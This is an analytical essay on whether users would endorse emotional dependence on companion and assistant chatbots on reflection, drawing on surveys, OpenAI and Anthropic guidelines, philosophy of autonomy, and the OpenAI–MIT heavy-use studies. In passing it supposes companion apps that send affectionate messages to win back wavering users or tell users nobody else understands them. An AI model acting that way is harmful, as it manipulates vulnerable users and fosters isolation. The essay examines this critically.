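# Emotional dependence on companion and assistant chatbots: would users endorse it on reflection?

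## Emotional reliance on chatbots and the endorsement test

Emotional reliance on a chatbot means turning to it for comfort or for help managing one's feelings. People can come to rely on both companion and assistant chatbots in this way. Companies sell companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, as friends, partners or characters to talk to over months or years. Assistant chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are general-purpose tools for writing, coding and looking things up, but some people also talk to them about a bad day or a failing marriage.

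People disagree about whether emotional reliance on chatbots is a problem. Anthropic has published one standard for deciding, the endorsement test, under which reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. The test is easy to apply to most of what people do with a chatbot, but hard to apply to emotional dependence.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) read chat histories donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI. Some of these users expected the chatbot to care about them, repeatedly returned to it for support, and grew less confident in their own judgement. In the earlier studies they review, a user's bond with a chatbot often deepens as the user discloses more, much as bonds between people do. Such bonds also form with assistant chatbots, and some users deliberately steer an assistant towards one.

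### Use, reliance, dependence and harm

A man who asks ChatGPT how to word a condolence letter and finds the exchange soothing is only using it. If he opens it whenever he feels anxious, he relies on it emotionally, which is neither good nor bad in itself. If an outage leaves him distressed or unable to get through the evening, he is emotionally dependent on it. The dependence is harmful if it makes him lose sleep or friends, or leaves him unable to run his life.

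The last step is about effects and leaves open what the man himself thinks of them. He may know how the evenings harm him and still think they are worth it. This distinction matters because if "harmful" simply meant "not endorsed", the endorsement test could never go wrong, and there would be nothing to examine.

Nguyen and colleagues instead call reliance *emotional overreliance* when it becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing, for example when the user struggles to disengage, defers important decisions to the chatbot or puts it ahead of other people. They count this separately from *relational harm*, the bad consequences that may follow. In 114 conversations from 110 users, excluding pure role-play, they found at least one overreliance behaviour in 63.2% and observable harm in 10.5%. So even if every case of harm occurred in a conversation with overreliance,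 about five in six of the overreliant conversations showed no observable harm.

That is some evidence that a strong pattern of reliance is not yet a harm, but it is weak evidence about slow harms. A transcript shows only the harm that appears in the conversation. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable dates, the median history spanned a tenth of a day, which is too short to show a friendship lapsing.

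### How common it is

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest figures for Britain in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They surveyed 2,028 adults, matched to the UK census, before a month-long trial of conversations with an AI. A third (33%) had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used a general-purpose assistant (68%), while few had used AI designed for companionship (5%). These are presumably percentages of the third who had sought this kind of contact, since 68% of the whole sample would exceed that group. The odds of having used AI this way fell by about 2% with each year of age, and people who used AI a great deal in general were eleven times more likely to have done so.

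The 33% figure may be somewhat high for the country as a whole, because the participants were people willing to talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. Matching the sample to the census on demographics does not correct for that.

American figures are lower. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them every day. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of all adults used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, so roughly one chatbot user in five has sought emotional support or advice from one. Both uses are more common among younger adults. In Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support,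 compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of those 65 and older. Companionship use ranged from 7% in the youngest group to 1% in the oldest.

A separate Pew report from the same month found that 12% of U.S. teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% used AI for casual conversation (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). These rates look closer to those of adults in their thirties and forties than to those of adults in their twenties, though the comparison is loose because the figures come from two separate surveys.

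Differences in the survey questions probably explain part of the gap between the two countries. The British question included "social interaction", which could cover a lot of idle chat, while Pew asked about support and companionship separately. Neither set of figures measures dependence. Pew asked whether people *ever* use a chatbot for emotional support or advice, so someone who once asked how to apologise to a sister could truthfully answer yes. The British weekly and daily figures come closer to measuring reliance, but they don't show what would happen if users lost access to the chatbot.

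OpenAI has used its own traffic to measure something closer to dependence. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that the estimate could change materially as its methods improve. The estimate also depends on what users type, so it may miss a person who is deeply attached to ChatGPT but uses it to plan meals.

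Gottfried and colleagues report that few adults in the February survey said chatbots affected their happiness or relationships; the most common answer was that chatbots neither helped nor hurt. Opinion about other people's use is harsher. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) covers a later Pew survey, of 3,488 US adults in June, in which 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness and 19% said they do more to help. Neither result shows what dependent users think, because they are a small minority in any national sample and their answers have little effect on the overall percentages.

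### The passage in Claude's constitution

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* to help train its Claude models, and treats it as the final authority on the values and behaviour it intends for them. In the section on helpfulness, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) tell Claude not to flatter users, and not to foster excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. They then give the endorsement test: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection."

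Their first example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. This person relies on Claude, would readily say so, and has nothing to regret. By their account, the situation changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer in some other way that engagement or dependence isn't in the person's interest.

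The example right after the exceptions is emotional support, which suggests that this is a case where dependence might not serve the person. Even so, if a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support in their life. An assistant could follow this advice perfectly without ever finding out whether the person would endorse the reliance.

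Two neighbouring passages help explain why Anthropic chose a test of this kind over a rule. In the first, Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when this does the person no good, might generalise from this and come to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. In the second, they say they want Claude to attend to people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. They consider moralising disrespectful, and flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation corrosive. An endorsement test could help Claude avoid both moralising and these corrosive behaviours, because Claude would consider what the user would think of the arrangement without having to decide for them what a good life contains.

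A related standard is that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. We return to such friends because they add something real to our lives, not out of compulsion. This standard concerns why a person returns, while the endorsement test concerns what they would think about returning. The two usually give the same result, but someone could return compulsively and, on reflection, not mind. Someone else could get real value from every conversation and still wish they took their troubles to their brother.

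This wording dates from 21 January 2026. Anthropic calls the constitution a living document and promises to keep an up-to-date version on its website, so the passage may change. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-access models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. But the test can be applied to users of any chatbot, including Replika, by asking whether they would approve of their reliance if they thought it through.

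### Why comfort is harder to judge than code

A person who asks a chatbot for code knows roughly what she is giving up, namely the skill of writing it herself. She finds out within minutes whether the program runs. If she changes her mind, she can take a course or ask a colleague. Receiving a working script also doesn't make her a worse judge of whether she should learn programming.

If a man has talked to a chatbot every night since his divorce, his reliance on it can directly affect the judgement that the endorsement test depends on. Nguyen and colleagues list deferring important judgements to the chatbot as one sign of overreliance, and he might defer to it on whether these evenings are good for him. Even if he never asks it, months of easy and patient company may change what he expects from people, and so the standard by which he compares them with the chatbot. His approval may therefore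 be partly a product of the habit he is judging.

The chatbot's influence on the divorced man's judgment can't be the whole objection to his endorsement, because human relationships influence judgment too. A long marriage changes what each partner wants and how each judges the marriage, but few people would dismiss the couple's approval of it for that reason. To discount the man's endorsement, one needs to say what is wrong with the chatbot's influence in particular.

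The pleasure is immediate, but the harms take longer to appear. A supportive reply at midnight can be appropriate, and so can the next one, while the hundredth can be part of a pattern in which the user has stopped calling anyone. In the donated transcripts, only 9.8% of users' turns contained an overreliance behaviour, and these turns were scattered through otherwise ordinary talk. In Kirk and colleagues' trial with a British sample, a chatbot built to seek a relationship lost some of its appeal over four weeks, while users' sadness at ending the conversations grew. A person who reflects in the first week therefore has different evidence from one who reflects in the fourth, and both have much less than someone looking back after two years.

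There is also no obvious point at which he has gone too far. Nguyen and colleagues observe that when people rely on AI for decisions, researchers have a fairly clear threshold for overreliance, which is accepting output that is wrong or harmful. Comfort has no equivalent of a wrong answer, so a threshold would require deciding how much comfort from a machine is too much. Nguyen and colleagues therefore look at the qualities of the reliance and set no limit on its amount.

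Finally, he may have no other source of support. The programmer compares Claude with a course, a textbook or a colleague. If he lost his friends when his marriage ended and can't afford a therapist, he is comparing the chatbot with having no one to talk to. He may well endorse it as the better of those two options, and he may be right to. But we can't infer much from his answer about whether he would still spend his evenings with the chatbot if he had a friend to call.

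A programmer who relies on a chatbot for code can usually see that she will lose some of her skill, and she can go on wanting it as it fades, whereas someone who relies on a chatbot for emotional support may stop wanting the ability they are losing. This difference can be exaggerated, since programming skills also fade slowly and the programmer may notice only when she needs them.

### OpenAI's standard

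In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In an announcement quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said the section was meant to keep people connected to the wider world and avoid patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section was root-level, a status OpenAI (2025) reserved for rules that neither developers nor users can override.

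In its account of its safety work from the same day, OpenAI is more specific about what it considers a problem. It separates healthy engagement from concerning use, and its example of concerning use is exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI mainly judges the attachment by what it displaces and does not mention what the user would think of it on reflection.

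The two standards will often condemn the same conversations. They part in cases like these:

- A widow has let her friendships lapse in favour of a nightly chat. She understands what she has lost, and says after much thought that she prefers it. By OpenAI's description her attachment is a concern, because it came at the expense of her relationships. Under the endorsement test it may be acceptable.
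- A student has friends, sleeps well and keeps up with his work, but he dislikes needing a chatbot to calm down and wishes he could stop. Nothing much has been displaced, so OpenAI's example doesn't describe him. He fails the endorsement test outright.

OpenAI has kept revising the Spec, and an update of 18 August 2026 clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The company openly favours protection for users under 18. Its commitments in *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* include putting teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, and encouraging offline relationships. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it aims to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", which is close to Anthropic's remarks about engagement.

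A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of these values, supporting human agency and care, bear on emotional reliance. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) worked through the changes and judged the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

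The emphasis on agency brings OpenAI somewhat closer to Anthropic, since endorsement is worth having when it comes from a person who can understand and choose for herself. But strengthening that ability doesn't require deferring to her verdict, so a company could do it and still overrule the widow.

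## What it takes to endorse a dependence

People sometimes want things that they would rather not want. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt based an account of free will on this fact in a 1971 essay, reprinted in *Free Will* (Watson, 1982). Much of the later work on what it means to endorse one's own desires builds on that essay or disputes it.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

In Frankfurt's terms, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as open Replika. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, as when a woman wants not to want the nightly conversation. Frankfurt cared most about *second-order volitions*, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. His example of a second-order desire without a second-order volition is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug, to understand them better, but does not want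 to take it.

Frankfurt then imagined three people with the same addiction, so strong that each will take the drug whatever he thinks about it.

- The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, he sides with the wish to refrain, and he loses every time.
- The wanton addict may feel both the craving and some aversion to the drug, but he doesn't care which of them wins.
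- The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If the craving began to fade, he would try to get it back.

The willing addict's will isn't free, since he would take the drug even if he hated wanting it. Frankfurt nonetheless held that the addict takes it freely, because he acts on a desire he wants to act on. Sripada (2017) observes in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that the willing and unwilling addicts both lack control over what they do but differ in whether the action expresses who they are.

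A person can endorse a compulsion. If a user can't get through an evening without ChatGPT, we don't yet know whether she minds, and even her approval wouldn't show that she could stop. Anyone applying the endorsement test has to find out separately whether she approves of the dependence and whether she could end it.

Frankfurt's account is not enough for the endorsement test. He was asking when people act freely and are responsible for what they do, and the willing addict may be responsible for a habit that is ruining him. Frankfurt also allowed that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake. A user who says without much thought that he likes needing his chatbot has endorsed the need in Frankfurt's sense, but hardly on reflection.

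Many chatbot users may be what Frankfurt called wantons, people who act on a desire without considering whether they want it to move them. Someone who opens the app on the bus each morning may never have asked himself whether he wants to be a person who does this. Frankfurt thought that adults act wantonly, some more often than others, so this needn't mean that anything is wrong with him. But if he hasn't asked the question, he has no answer to report. We can then ask only about hypothetical endorsement, meaning whether he would endorse the habit if he thought about it.

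### Why a higher desire should count for more

Gary Watson objected in an essay that a second-order desire is only one more desire. Suppose a man wants to stop wanting the nightly chat because he grew up believing that men shouldn't need comforting. Calling this desire "higher" doesn't explain why it should represent him more than his desire for the chat does. We could ask whether he wants to have the higher desire, but the answer would depend on a third-order desire, which would raise the same question, and so on without end.

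Frankfurt had seen the problem, and replied that a person can end the series without being arbitrary if he commits himself so decisively to one desire that no further question arises for him. Watson thought this was arbitrary, since refusing to go on asking doesn't give the desire any authority. Frankfurt later appealed to wholeheartedness and to being satisfied with one's desires. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, grants that these ideas stop the regress, but argues that Frankfurt's notion of identification is too strong for its purpose and his notion of satisfaction too weak.

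According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt came to understand identifying with a desire as accepting it, which doesn't require approving of it. A man may accept that he needs the chatbot at night, much as he accepts his bad knee, without thinking it's a good thing. Anthropic uses the word "endorse", so his acceptance wouldn't be enough.

Watson himself proposed looking at a person's values, the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. He warned that a desire can distort someone's judgement while it lasts. A person who has just eaten still thinks it's worth eating when hungry, so hunger isn't distorting her view of food. Other desires make their object seem worthwhile only while they last, and she later regrets acting on them. Similarly, if a woman who turns to a chatbot at one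 in the morning still thinks at lunch the next day that talking to it on bad nights is worthwhile, her approval doesn't come from the craving alone.

### How the approval came about

Reflecting in a cool moment does not protect a person from an influence that has changed their values. The citizens of *Brave New World* might have the second-order desires that Frankfurt asks for, even though their rulers conditioned them to have those desires. Watson admits in his introduction to the anthology that his own account has the same weakness.

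Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, argued that a person is autonomous only if she came to identify with her motives free of certain influences, a condition he called procedural independence. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes his wording that no influence may make the process of identification "in some way alien to the individual". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists manipulation, coercion, psychological disturbance and unacceptable social conditioning among the influences the condition excludes. On this view, a user's approval of her dependence counts for less if her companion chatbot has spent months telling her that nobody else understands her.

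The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the obvious objection that someone still has to spell the condition out. Every attachment is shaped by influences, including attachments between people, and the words "alien" and "unacceptable" don't specify which influences are objectionable. A defender of Dworkin can reply that the condition is useful in clear cases, and that Dworkin had a reason to leave the rest open. His condition lets people adopt any way of life as long as they adopt it on their own, and a stricter condition might rule out lives that its author happens to dislike. I find this reply only half convincing, because most chatbot users are not clear cases.

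John Christman's criterion for autonomy depends on how a person reacts, or would react, to the way her desire developed. Quante (2012), in *Assessing “non-alienation” in John Christman’s conception of personal autonomy*, describes him as starting from Frankfurt and Dworkin and adding the person's history. In Christman (1991), *Autonomy and Personal History*, as quoted in Mele (1993), *History and Personal Autonomy*, a desire is autonomous if it meets three conditions. First, the person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance is not due to something that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

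Suppose a woman learns that her companion app sent affectionate messages whenever she seemed to be losing interest. For Christman, whether her attachment is autonomous depends on how she would have reacted if she had noticed this at the time. It can still be autonomous if she wouldn't have minded, but not if she would have deleted the app, even if she now treasures the companion. Christman also accepts that someone could autonomously want an unusual process to shape her choices. A man who picks the most seductive companion he can find because he wants to fall for it could therefore be autonomous in his attachment.

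A user may still be unable to judge her attachment freely after learning how it arose. Robert Young suggested that a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it, or could get free of it, once she knows where it came from. Christman replied that conditioning can be strong enough to control what she identifies with even after she learns the desire's source.

Mele found a gap in Christman's conditions, which require rationality only when the person reflects on how the desire developed. Someone might have thought sensibly while her attachment was forming but have since lost the ability to think clearly about it. Christman replied in correspondence that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present. He later changed the central question to whether the person would feel alienated from the desire, meaning that she couldn't fit it into an acceptable story of her life.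 This test is more forgiving, and the woman who would once have deleted the app might now pass it.

### What a better-informed person would want

A user can meet all of Christman's conditions and still be wrong about what the habit is doing to her. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. If a woman would lose interest in her companion chatbot once she saw clearly what it was doing to her friendships, her desire for it is not rational by this standard. If the desire would survive, Brandt's account doesn't consider how it arose.

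In the 1980s, Peter Railton argued that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of himself would want his actual self to want, rather than what that version would want for himself. A man who knew everything about how his companion chatbot produces its replies might find it too dull to talk to, but he could still want his lonelier and less informed self to go on talking to it.

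Christman objects to using such a standard as an account of autonomy, because an objective analysis of all the relevant information, whatever the person herself knows or wants, has little to do with the decisions of real people. An idealised user might endorse giving up the chatbot while the real user, asked every week, wants to keep it. Railton can answer that the informed adviser is the same person, advising someone with her own temperament and circumstances. He can add that he was describing what is good for her, which doesn't settle who may decide. Her brother could believe that a better-informed version of her would quit and still have no right to delete the app.

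Both sides understate the practical difficulty. Nobody has all the relevant facts about how decades with a companion chatbot affect a person, because nobody has lived with one that long, so a usable test has to rely on the facts people can get.

### What exactly the person approves of

A user who says she is glad to have her chatbot may be approving of any of several things. For example, a nurse might start talking to a companion chatbot after night shifts and come to talk to it every day. She may be glad of the hour she spent with it after a patient died, but less happy that she opens it on days when nothing has happened. Or she may like the habit but dislike that it has led her to stop phoning her sister. Or she may mind neither the habit nor its effect on her phone calls, but still resent the messages that drew her back whenever she stayed away.

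Frankfurt asks about the desire behind the habit. Brandt and Railton consider the habit's effects on a user's life, while Dworkin and Christman look at the process that produced the attachment. Anthropic's phrase "forms of reliance" most naturally means the habit. But it's hard to judge a habit apart from its effects, so the user's endorsement should cover both. Her approval of a single conversation is much weaker evidence that she endorses the dependence, since she could enjoy every conversation and still want to stop, as a smoker can with cigarettes.

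How much the process matters is harder to decide. Suppose the nurse resents the messages, turned them off a year ago, and still wants to talk to the chatbot. Under Christman's 1991 conditions, her desire isn't autonomous, because she would have resisted the way it developed. That seems too strict. People make lasting friends in jobs they took because a recruiter misled them, and they don't have to give up those friends when they find out. It matters more whether the influence still affects her judgement. If it doesn't, she can weigh the bad beginning along with everything else she knows.

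### Willing reliance on other people

Self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, holds that a person can be both dependent and autonomous. Ryan, La Guardia and colleagues (2005), in *On the interpersonal regulation of emotions*, define dependence as relying on someone else for resources or support. Its opposite is independence, whereas the opposite of autonomy is feeling controlled or coerced. A person can therefore depend on others willingly, or cope alone because someone has pressured her to. Researchers in this tradition have something close to an endorsement test for human relationships. They say that a person has autonomy in a relationship if she fully endorses being in it, rather than staying because of guilt or pressure, or without knowing why.

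Ryan and colleagues tested the idea in three studies of students. They asked 195 undergraduates whom they would turn to when they were depressed, anxious, proud or confused. Those more willing to rely on other people also reported somewhat greater wellbeing (a correlation of 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The students turned more to a parent who supported their autonomy, for example by listening to their view of a problem, and less to one who tried to control them.

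A study of 160 other undergraduates suggested why reliance might help. Reliance was associated with feeling competent, close to others and free to be oneself in the relationship. Once Ryan and colleagues controlled for those feelings, reliance no longer predicted wellbeing. In a third study, of 557 students in the United States, Russia, Turkey and South Korea, average reliance differed between countries, but reliance on family and reliance on friends were both associated with greater wellbeing overall.

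Mothers were an exception. Students who relied heavily on a mother who did not meet their psychological needs had the lowest wellbeing of all. Ryan and colleagues suspect that some students feel compelled to turn to their mothers however their mothers respond, whereas they can choose their friends. The researchers had not predicted this result, found nothing similar for fathers, partners or best friends, and asked for a replication. If the result replicates, it fits the view that reliance does people less good when they don't feel free to go elsewhere.

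Seeking support willingly may also help people get it. *Social Support in Intimate Relationships* found that people who sought support willingly asked for it more directly and positively, and that this brought them more support from their partners.

These results don't transfer easily to a man who can't sleep without Replika. Ryan and colleagues measured emotional reliance, meaning willingness to turn to someone, but not what happens when that person is gone. In their first study, reliance had almost no correlation (-0.03) with an older scale that is closer to emotional dependence and covers fear of being alone and pain at disapproval. All three studies were also correlational, so happier students may find it easier to turn to others. And users might report that a chatbot listens to their point of view without benefiting from this as they would with a person. The studies support the claim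 that relying on others needn't reduce autonomy, but for dependence on a chatbot, the claim still rests mostly on Frankfurt's example of the willing addict.

### Five conditions

These accounts allow a more exact statement of the endorsement test. A dependence passes if the person would approve of the habit and its effects on her life under the following conditions:

- *Information:* she knows the main facts about the chatbot and about what the habit is doing to her.
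- *Time:* she has lived with the habit long enough to see some of its effects, and she still approves when the craving has passed.
- *Independence from the chatbot:* neither the chatbot nor the company behind it has shaped her judgement in a way that stops her from questioning the attachment.
- *Real alternatives:* she has other sources of comfort that she could actually use.
- *Capacity:* she can understand and weigh what is at stake.

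The list combines ideas from several philosophers, none of whom gives it in this form. The information condition comes mainly from Brandt and Railton, and the independence condition from Dworkin and Christman. The time condition combines Watson's cool moment with the need to see effects that build up slowly. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, similarly argues that procedural conditions work once they cover the past, present and future in which a choice emerges. The capacity condition falls under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) calls competency conditions, which include rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception.

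The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody has. The five conditions are useful only if they require no more than basic autonomy. If a user had to understand how the company trained its model and be free of every influence on her judgement, no dependence on a chatbot would meet the conditions. Dependence on a spouse would also fail a standard that strict.

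The condition on alternatives is the disputed one. Some philosophers hold that a person isn't autonomous if her circumstances severely constrain her, however freely she reflected or chose to enter them. Critics reply that this counts people as autonomous only if they live in ways the theorist finds acceptable. Frankfurt's essay also seems to count against the condition, because he held that the willing addict's responsibility doesn't depend on whether he had other options, but the endorsement test isn't about responsibility. For someone like the divorced man who has lost his friends, it may be better to treat the lack of alternatives as a reason to give his approval less weight than as an automatic failure of the test.

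If a person meets all five conditions, her own answer settles whether she endorses the dependence. Otherwise we have to estimate what she would say if she did meet them, and the further she is from meeting them, the more we are guessing.

### Four users

A 71-year-old widower talks to Replika every night and sees his friends every Thursday. An outage last winter left him miserable for two days, so he is emotionally dependent on it. He knows that it's software, he has used it for two years, and his mind is sound. Over coffee in the afternoon, he says that it has made the nights bearable and that he wouldn't change the arrangement. He can also take his troubles to his friends, whose opinions the chatbot hasn't shaped. He therefore endorses his dependence on reflection. Like Frankfurt's willing addict, he can endorse it even though he can't easily do without it. We would have to reconsider if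 he stopped seeing his friends on Thursdays.

An office worker allows herself twenty minutes a day with a companion chatbot and goes over the limit most evenings. She is like the unwilling addict, and her dependence fails the test even if she enjoys every conversation. Watson pointed out that upbringing can leave a person with an aversion she doesn't agree with, such as a horror of divorce that persists when she sees no reason to stay married. If the worker wanted to cut down only because her family had taught her that talking to a chatbot was shameful, that wish might not really be hers. But she wants to cut down because she is tired at work, and she has been saying so since the spring. Her dependence fails because she wants to cut down, not because she has been unable to. The willing addict couldn't cut down either, but his dependence passes the test because he has no wish to.

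*A housebound man* who has nobody else heatedly defends his companion chatbot. He understands what it is, has had it for years and can argue his case well. But he has nobody whose opinion he could compare with the chatbot's, so it is hard to tell how independent his judgement is. For Frankfurt, his wholehearted approval would be enough to make the desire his own, but a philosopher who also requires real options would disagree. His lack of options may have shaped his preference, making it what philosophers call an adaptive preference, but it may also be a sound judgement about the options he has.

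The man might drop the companion at once if people came to visit, but it wouldn't follow that he should drop it while nobody does. Railton's version of the question suits his case better than asking what he would say if he had friends, because the informed adviser has to advise him as he is. Such an adviser might well tell him to keep the companion and to look for visitors too. That would support his keeping it for now, but it wouldn't show that he would choose it over human company.

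A 15-year-old talks to a companion chatbot every day after school and gives good reasons for it. She can certainly have desires about her own desires, and Frankfurt classed only very young children as wantons. It is less clear whether she can weigh this particular dependence. Legal tests of capacity apply to specific decisions, so she may be able to make some and not others. If she has had the companion for a year, she can tell whether she likes it, but she can't yet know how it will affect her friendships as an adult.

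It is also unclear whether a user's present or later judgment should count. A teenager may approve at 15 of a habit that she will regret at 25, or resent a restriction that she will later be glad of. Asking her as an adult doesn't fully solve the problem, because the companion may have helped form the values she uses to judge it. Parents shape their children's values too, but most parents care how their children's lives turn out, while a company selling a companion may care mainly that she keeps using it.

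## What studies of heavy users show about the effects

To make an informed judgment about her dependence, the office worker who overruns her twenty-minute limit most evenings needs some idea of what heavy use does to people like her. Researchers have studied several thousand chatbot users since 2024, but they count very different people as heavy users. Most of their results show only what accompanies heavy use, and it is harder to establish whether heavy use is the cause.

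### Heavy voice users of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two linked studies of ChatGPT, an analysis of ordinary use and a randomised trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports the analysis and summarises the trial. The trial also has its own paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

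To study ordinary use, the researchers listed the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages on a given day in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to ChatGPT aloud. They did this on a rolling basis from late 2024. Anyone who made the list once stayed on it, so one day of very heavy use was enough to make someone a "power user". The researchers compared these power users with a random sample of voice users.

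To protect privacy, only a language model read the conversations. It labelled them for signs of emotional involvement, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Power users showed every sign more often than the comparison group, and a few signs more than twice as often. But in a subset of about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English to ChatGPT, most people showed most of the signs rarely or never. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. So most people who talked to ChatGPT a great deal were not relying on it emotionally, or at least not in a way that a classifier could detect.

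Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 responses to a short survey, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users answered much like the other respondents, but were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to someone face to face. Only a minority in either group held these views. The survey was an optional pop-up on the website, and voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey may have missed many of the heaviest voice users.

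The researchers then followed the power users for up to three months. For everyone with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that showed a given sign. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small number of users showed a clear rise. This is some evidence, though not strong, against the idea that heavy use normally escalates. People entered the group on an unusually busy day, so some may simply have returned to their normal use. OpenAI also didn't know enough about users' lives to tell whether a rise came from the chatbot or from something else, such as a bereavement.

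Usage records also can't show whether the people behind them were lonely or well. For that, the two organisations needed the trial.

### The 28-day trial

Fang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people, gave each a ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants received $100 if they completed the study, but only 981 (about 39%) did.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of ChatGPT and one of three daily tasks, for nine conditions in total. One version used text, one used a voice with an engaging personality, and one used a voice with a cooler, more professional personality. Some participants received a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, and others received a practical one, such as budgeting. The rest talked about whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness (on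 a scale from 1 to 4), social contact with other people (0 to 5), and emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it (both 1 to 5).

The assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes. Every participant used a chatbot, and the study compared kinds of chatbot and kinds of conversation, so this result does not show that chatbots are harmless. On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, but they also socialised less. Without a group that had no chatbot, the study cannot show whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

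Phang and colleagues report that, for the same amount of use, people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text, and reported less problematic use. At longer durations, people using the cooler voice had less social contact and more problematic use than people using text.

These adjusted comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but the time people then spend may depend on their condition. Among the tenth who used ChatGPT most, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set task. Suppose the engaging voice leads moderately lonely people to talk for hours, while only very lonely people spend that long on text. Among people with equally long hours, voice users would then have started out less lonely than text users, and the voice would seem beneficial even if it didn't help them.

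Outcomes were more clearly related to how much people chose to use the chatbot. Most participants used it for close to the required total of 140 minutes, but a few used it for far longer. The researchers divided participants into tenths by total time, and the heaviest-using tenths showed significant falls in social contact and significant rises in emotional dependence and problematic use. People who used the chatbot more were also lonelier at the end of the study.

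Each tenth held only about 98 people. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so their figures leave out any changes during that week.

### Why the second result does not show causation

Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and whatever led some of them to use it heavily may also have made their month worse. Suppose two men begin the trial equally lonely, and in the second week one of them loses his job. He starts talking to ChatGPT for an hour a night, sees less of his former colleagues and ends the month lonelier than the other man. Losing his job could explain both his heavy use and his loneliness, and the chatbot may have done him no harm or even helped. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start doesn't solve this problem, because the two men started out equally lonely.

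Loneliness may also drive the use. In the same trial, people who reported more loneliness beforehand were more likely to talk about emotional matters with the chatbot. The wording of the questionnaires may also explain part of the link between heavy use and problematic use, since someone who spends hours on a chatbot is likely to agree with items about spending too long on it.

Outcomes generally got worse as use increased, and researchers often treat such a gradient as a sign of causation. But the same gradient would appear if unhappier people used the chatbot more, even if the chatbot had no effect on them.

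None of this shows that heavy use is harmless, because a chatbot that drew people away from their friends would produce the same results. To find out whether heavy use has that effect, researchers would have to assign the *amount* of use at random. They couldn't reasonably tell lonely people to spend four hours a day with a chatbot for a year, but they could ask a random half of existing heavy users to cut down for a few months. The office worker would learn far more from a trial like that than from another survey.

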